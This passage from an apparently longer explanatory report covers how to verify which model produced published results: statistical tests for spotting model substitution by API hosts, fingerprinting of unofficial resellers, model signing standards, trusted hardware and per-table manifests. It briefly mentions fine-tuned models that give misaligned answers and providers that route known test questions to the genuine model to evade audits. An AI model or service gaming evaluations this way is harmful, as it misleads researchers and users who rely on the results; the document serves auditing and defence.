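Judging by its name and tiny distance, the first model is a copy of Meta's weights under another account. The next, a fine-tuned model, is more than 2,000 times as far away. That gap makes it easy to tell a copy from a related model, even though the two copies' scores don't match perfectly.

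The map is less useful for telling apart two fine-tuned models that differ mainly in how they treat users. Two models trained on insecure code could assign similar probabilities to encyclopedia articles even if only one of them gives misaligned answers. The passages used to compare such models should include conversations like those the paper tested.

Developers who keep a model private could still publish its log-likelihoods for a standard set of passages. Ten thousand log-likelihoods take up about 40 kilobytes. If Meta had published them for the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, anyone could have measured how much that version differed from the weights Meta released.

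### Testing a hosted service

Many papers test models through a company's API, which may return only text. If the model's weights are public, outsiders can at least compare the API's answers with answers generated from those weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, the standard statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a local copy of the weights, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are with the maximum mean discrepancy:

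MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the local copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and E is the average over pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose the local copy answers "gold is safe" and "gold is good", while the service answers "gold is risky" and "cash is risky". The two local answers have the same word in two positions, and so do the two service answers. A local answer and a service answer match in 1.5 positions on average. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. To check whether chance could produce a value that large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original,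 the two sources probably differ.

In simulations with 20 to 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, Gao and colleagues found that the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or a watermark. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It could usually detect fine-tuning, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

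They then tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them (35%) gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose copies all passed.

Those failures don't mean that 11 services had swapped the model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B gave less varied answers than Meta's weights, but that might be because of quantization or because the service ignored the requested temperature. The result is also more than two years old, so it shouldn't be used to judge the same companies now.

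### Services that mix or disguise models

Cai and colleagues later simulated a provider that tried to avoid detection by sending a fifth of its requests to a quantized copy, and found that the MMD test did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself was also unreliable, because a system prompt can make it give another name and few models can correctly report their own size or precision.

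Log probabilities are much more informative than text, and Cai and colleagues call them the strongest software check. But in March 2025, four of the 11 providers they listed didn't return any. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those questions to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and needs only one answer to each. The tester ranks that answer among many produced by a local copy of the genuine model. If the models are the same, the API's answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

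Closed models are harder to check because there is no local copy. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 supposed copies of well-known models from three of the most popular services by sending set questions and matching the answers to a database of model "fingerprints". Eleven matched a model other than the one advertised. On two services, the supposed GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

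The fingerprints were fairly accurate when Zhang and colleagues tested them on services they had set up themselves. The fingerprints wrongly flagged 3% of the cases without a substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions, while the MMD test missed about 19% of the substitutions. Some of the 11 mismatches involved closely related models, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee a reliable result. All three resellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the fingerprint of the right model, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Under one jailbreak, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold copies about 0.67. A safety paper that relied on one of these resellers would have made Gemini look safer than it was.

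Honest hosts cause trouble too, because they choose their own temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words. A sensitive test may flag these choices as a different model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by giving each answer a score under the claimed weights:

z = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative log-likelihood, so improbable answers have high surprisal. The method finds the temperature at which the scores of all the answers balance around zero, which corrects for most of the effect of a host's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest host's settings would produce.

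Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest hosts of two open models, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. A test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor. When they adjusted the two older tests to allow for the same variation among honest hosts, neither could detect a service that answered 10% of requests with another model. They had to adapt the older tests for this comparison, so it may be somewhat unfair to those tests.

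The table shows how often the new method detected 10% substitution for Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

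The previous release was the hardest to detect. This is a problem for anyone checking a paper, because a released model that differs from the evaluated one is usually a close relative, whereas a provider saving money might substitute a very different model. The experiments also replaced at most 25% of the answers, so they don't measure how well the method works when every answer comes from the wrong version.

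A provider can make the check much stronger by revealing the seed it used for sampling. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD and rank tests only compare distributions of answers. With the seed, a tester can repeat the same random draws and check individual tokens.

### What a signature proves

Anyone who downloads a model can check its files against a published hash, but they also need to know who published the hash. They can check this if the model is signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing software lists every file in a model with its hash, then signs the list with a private key that only the publisher should have. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the publisher signed the list and that the files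 haven't changed since.

A valid signature therefore shows where the files came from and that they are intact, but not that anyone tested them. If the Heron-Med team signed its retrained June weights, the signature would be valid, but the paper's 20% misalignment rate would still have been measured on the March weights.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), allows for signed statements about test results as well. It separates claims about a file's integrity from claims about how the model was made and claims about its properties, such as a benchmark score. A signed score is useful because the signer can't later deny having published it, but if the team loaded the wrong checkpoint, the signed score will be for the wrong model. The paper also recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, since someone could alter the files before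 publication.

The OpenSSF standard doesn't yet handle test results well. Version 1.1 of the signing software came out around October 2025. In a July episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Maruseac said that version 1.2 would follow soon and that each signature file could still hold only one claim. Version 2 is supposed to combine many claims in one file, including evaluation scores and statements that one model is a quantized copy of another. The working group hadn't settled on a format, and one proposal put each claim on its own line, which would let someone delete an unfavorable claim.

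Adoption of model signing is uneven. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software also creates signatures, but that model hubs and the programs that load models still needed to adopt the standard more widely.

Special hardware could link a score to a model more directly. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it ran and the data it used. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights at startup, so that every later statement refers to that exact model. *PAL\*M* (2026) applies the idea to evaluation by having the hardware certify that a score came from a particular model, tokenizer and test dataset.

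Hardware certification is the only approach here that could prove which weights produced a score to a stranger who trusts the hardware's manufacturer. The slowdown seems tolerable. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3% in total output with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15% with one. But authors have to use the hardware during the original evaluation, so it can't help with papers already published. It also doesn't stop them from running an evaluation ten times and publishing only the certificate for the best result.

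### A manifest for each results table

Authors can get most of the practical benefit without special hardware by publishing a manifest, a small file that lists the exact model and settings used for each table of results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for a government agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. The agency would sign a public list of hashes for the approved model, prompt template, scoring rules and software, and store it in a public log so that nobody could change it unnoticed.

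For the Heron-Med paper, suppose that one table reports the main results, another repeats them at temperature 0, and a third tests the retrained model. The manifest could look like this, with every hash written out in full in the real file:

| | Main results | Temperature 0 | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 7c41e0b… | 7c41e0b… | e8f3a17… |
| Hash of the weights | 5b0e… | 5b0e… | c94d… |
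| Hash of the tokenizer and chat template | 19fa… | 19fa… | 19fa… |
| System prompt | None | None | None |
| Precision | 16 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, 100 answers per question | Temperature 0, 1 answer per question | Temperature 1.0, 100 answers per question |
| Hash of the list of software versions | 70d3… | 70d3… | a18c… |
| Hash of the questions and judge's instructions | e266… | e266… | e266… |
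| Hash of the raw answers | 3f97… | b05a… | 8d41… |

A reader can see that the first two tables describe the same weights and the third doesn't. The evaluation in the third table also used different software versions, so the retraining may not explain the whole difference in its results.

The evaluation script should write the manifest itself, using the files it has just loaded. If the authors copy the hashes from the hub months later, the manifest will record what they believe they tested, and many mismatches arise that way. Automation also prevents the gaps that owners leave when they fill in fields by hand. Ajibode and colleagues point out that a model's configuration file is usually present because the most popular software can't load the model without it.

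A manifest only states which model the authors say they evaluated. If they also publish the raw answers, outsiders can check that claim by calculating how probable the answers are under the listed weights. This should expose many honest mistakes, though a rerun with nearly the same behavior might go undetected.

Keeping all this takes little computing time, storage or money. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing Heron-Med's 14 gigabytes of weights takes 28 seconds, and the manifest is a few kilobytes. The 800 answers behind the main results would fill at most about 7 megabytes, assuming four bytes per token. At the Hugging Face storage price given earlier, keeping the weights for ten years would cost about $20. Keeping 50 models of that size for a paper would cost about $1,000, or much less if the team trained adapters and kept only those. A researcher's time would probably cost more than the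 storage, with perhaps a day needed to add the manifest to the evaluation script and a few minutes to check it whenever the team reruns a result.
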